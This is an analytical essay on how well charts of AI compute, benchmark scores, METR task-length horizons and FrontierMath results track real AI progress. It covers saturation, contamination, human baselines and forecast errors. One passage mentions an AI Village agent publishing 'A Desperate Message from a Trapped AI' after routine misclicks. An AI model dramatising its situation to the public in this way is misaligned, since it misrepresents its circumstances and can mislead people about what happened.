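The supply of chips may be a tighter constraint. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can increase their computation faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. Epoch AI says the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their computation could grow only about as fast as chip production. Growth would then slow around the date in Roser's endnote, or a little earlier.

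## What charts of test scores and task length can show

Computation is only an input, so Our World in Data also charts what AI systems can do. *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* covers 12 benchmarks, with data from 1998 to 2023. On each benchmark, the human score counts as zero and the first AI score as –100. That first score is the best AI result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, as Contextual AI explains. Every other score gets its place from the formula

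chart value = 100 × (score – human score) / (human score – first score).

The denominator is the gap between AI and human scores when the test came out, and it differs from test to test. Suppose people average 90% on two tests, and the first AI systems scored 80% on one and 50% on the other, leaving gaps of 10 and 40 points. If AI then gains five points on both, its line rises from –100 to –50 on the first test but only to –87.5 on the second. The same gain looks four times as large on the test where AI started closer to the human score.

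A perfect score would also appear at different heights, +100 on the first test and +25 on the second, so a line's height above zero is a poor guide to how far AI has outperformed people. The date when a line crosses zero is more reliable because it doesn't depend on AI's initial score.

The lines on the chart carry only general labels, which make the results sound broader than they are. Our World in Data calls GSM8K "Math problem-solving", though it consists of school-level word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. It calls HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likely continuation of a scenario, "Predictive reasoning", and BIG-Bench Hard "Complex reasoning".

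The difference was large in mathematics. In 2023, models were approaching the human score on GSM8K. More than a year later, they could solve only 2% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, until OpenAI's o3 raised the score to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### The purpose of the original figure

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) captioned the first version of the figure "Benchmark saturation over time for popular benchmarks". A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The figure was used to show that machines had once taken decades to pass human scores but now often took only a few years. Kiela and colleagues presented this as real progress and credited better algorithms and more computing power.

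Kiela and colleagues then warned readers against concluding that the models had human-like command of language, citing evidence that isn't in the figure. Models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another couldn't get above 50% on later rounds of a similar test, which used examples people had written to fool them. Other researchers had misled question-answering systems by adding one sentence to a passage. Kiela and colleagues concluded that standard tests overstate what models can do.

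The figure was about both saturation and speed, and Our World in Data kept the point about speed. In their 2023 update, Kiela and his co-authors mention that scientists and publications had also used the figure as a quick way to show accelerating progress. They don't object, though they call the old plot "hopelessly outdated". It would be unfair to call the site's chart a misuse, but a reader who sees only the chart misses the evidence that the models that passed the human scores failed on slightly different questions.

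### Objections and replies

Roser answers two objections in the endnotes to *The brief history of artificial intelligence*. In the second endnote, he notes that AI took more than a decade to approach human scores in handwriting and speech recognition, but only a few years on newer tests. He warns against making too much of this, because the line for language understanding would have climbed more slowly if researchers had started testing it much earlier. This is a good reply, and in it he concedes that some of the apparent acceleration comes from when the tests began.

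According to Kiela and his co-authors, another change instead makes the newer curves a little less steep. Researchers used to train a model on examples of the task before testing it, but they now often show it only a few examples or none.

In the third endnote, Roser writes that outside tests, models "can fail in surprising ways" and don't reliably match people. So he accepts the objection, but the warning doesn't appear on the chart's own data page.

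Giattino made a similar point years later in a note, signed "Charlie", in Our World in Data's newsletter *The OWID Brief*. He wrote that benchmarks often test narrow, well-defined tasks and that it's hard to tell how the results translate to the real world. His example was the AI Village, a project that gives AI agents computers and open-ended goals. The agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised a gathering of 23 people in a park, but one of them published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" after days of simple misclicks.

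Roser's two endnotes don't cover the choice of tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counted 190 benchmarks in a review of 61 documents, so 12 is a small selection, and it is unlikely to be a neutral one. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass, and a test rarely becomes famous if nobody makes progress on it. A chart of well-known benchmarks will therefore mostly contain rising lines.

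They also don't discuss contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. The questions and answers for GSM8K and HumanEval, the chart's programming test, are online and could easily end up in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

The human baselines are also shaky. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human scores from the literature, lists two for MMLU, the test that the chart labels "General knowledge tests". Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. A model that scores 60% is therefore far above the crowd workers but far below the experts. For HellaSwag, the human score of 95.6% is the majority vote of five crowd workers, which may be better than most of them would do alone. The choice of human baseline matters more than the starting score because it changes the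 date at which AI "passes" people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason not to predict the future from such curves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the thesis of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that there are many steps between a more capable model and an effect on society, and that the effects come when people use AI. Their thesis doesn't depend on model progress stalling, and they tell readers who came round to it because GPT-5 was disappointing that they may not have understood it. Someone could accept every score on the chart and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, because the disagreement is mostly about how quickly people and organisations will put AI to use.

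Other researchers worry that benchmarks now hide progress. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the next model can't score much higher, however much more capable it is. In this view, a flat line at the top of the chart reflects the test's limit and isn't evidence that AI has stopped improving. Both positions can be right, because a saturated test can exaggerate how useful a model is at work and also fail to show how much the next one has improved.

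### The length of tasks

Measuring task length postpones the ceiling, because researchers can add longer tasks. The time horizon of 20 minutes that Our World in Data reported in May 2025 was for OpenAI's o3 at 80% success. At 50% success, METR put o3's time horizon at 92 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. Both figures come from one curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results, which gives the chance of success on a task from the time it takes a person. The curve can be written as

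*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the 50% horizon and *k* a number for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For o3, the two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.9. The same curve gives it a 20% chance on tasks of about seven hours, so the horizon is a point on a fairly gentle slope. Tasks just beyond it are only slightly harder for the system than tasks just short of it.

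o3's 50% horizon is 4.6 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of 2.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches any given task length about nine months later at 80% than at 50%. Our World in Data chose the stricter 80% threshold, which is closer to what an employer would need.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every task of that length. More attempts can help on tasks with mixed results, but not on those the system always fails.

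By November 2026, the horizon had reached about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports this figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The week-long figure comes from an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for which METR added much longer tasks. If the figure is for METR's usual 50% threshold, AI reached days-long tasks about 18 months after Our World in Data raised the possibility. At the 80% threshold, the horizon had passed three hours by April 2026, nine times o3's figure.

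Estimates for the best models are much less precise than the trend line makes them look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Few of the tasks were that long, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would take. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

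The set of tasks also affects the slope. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold to 17-fold a year.

All of these tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, which would make the horizons look much shorter.

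Wiblin also explains why AI does so well on such tasks. Developers can train a model by letting it attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that a computer marks as correct. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, so AI will tend to improve faster on them than on other work.

METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. Two tasks are too few to show a trend, but they support METR's warning that time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work.

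### FrontierMath

A chart of FrontierMath scores could go out of date within months. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* covers 300 problems in the first three tiers of difficulty and leaves out the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. Models get a point only for a correct final answer and may use the programming language Python. In April 2026, the chart still used data from January, when the record was about 41%.

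The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September. Anyone still relying on the April version would have thought that models failed most of the problems. However, leaving out Tier 4 probably made AI look somewhat better at the whole benchmark than it was.

High scores by OpenAI's models call for some caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems. But in September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Nobody could have leaked the answers to those problems, so these solutions are better evidence of mathematical ability than any test score. However, mathematical answers can be checked, and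 success in mathematics may not carry over to work without clear answers.

### How well the curves have predicted

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts but about a third of what models had reached by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, eight months later than it did.

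Another group's forecasts for 2025 were also too low, but by less. In Epoch AI's comparison, the group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Its forecasts were further off on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against 82%).

Extending a trend line would have beaten many of these forecasts if the forecaster had based it on the right period. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

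Cotra had the same problem a year later. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, and within weeks Opus 4.6 made that look far too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was about 40 hours, or one working week, which is well above her first guess and well below her second.

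None of these curves would have predicted the breakthrough in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of that kind around 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasts about the economy held up best. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects on society lag well behind capabilities. But people who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2030s would also have expected little change by 2026, so the evidence doesn't settle which view is right.

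### Evidence from real work

Workplace data give a much lower estimate of what AI can do alone than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. For the best models in early September, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

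Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from an index of many benchmarks; METR did not measure it. It is far above the six hours that Todd expects for the end of the year, but even six hours would be 30 times OpenAI's figure. Part of the gap may arise because staff sometimes give AI impossible tasks (an objection Naam discusses), whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. This seems unlikely to explain a factor of 30. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

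AI that can work alone only on short tasks can still be useful to people who check its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate in its title, and reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, so it shares many of the weaknesses of other test-score curves. METR also saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.
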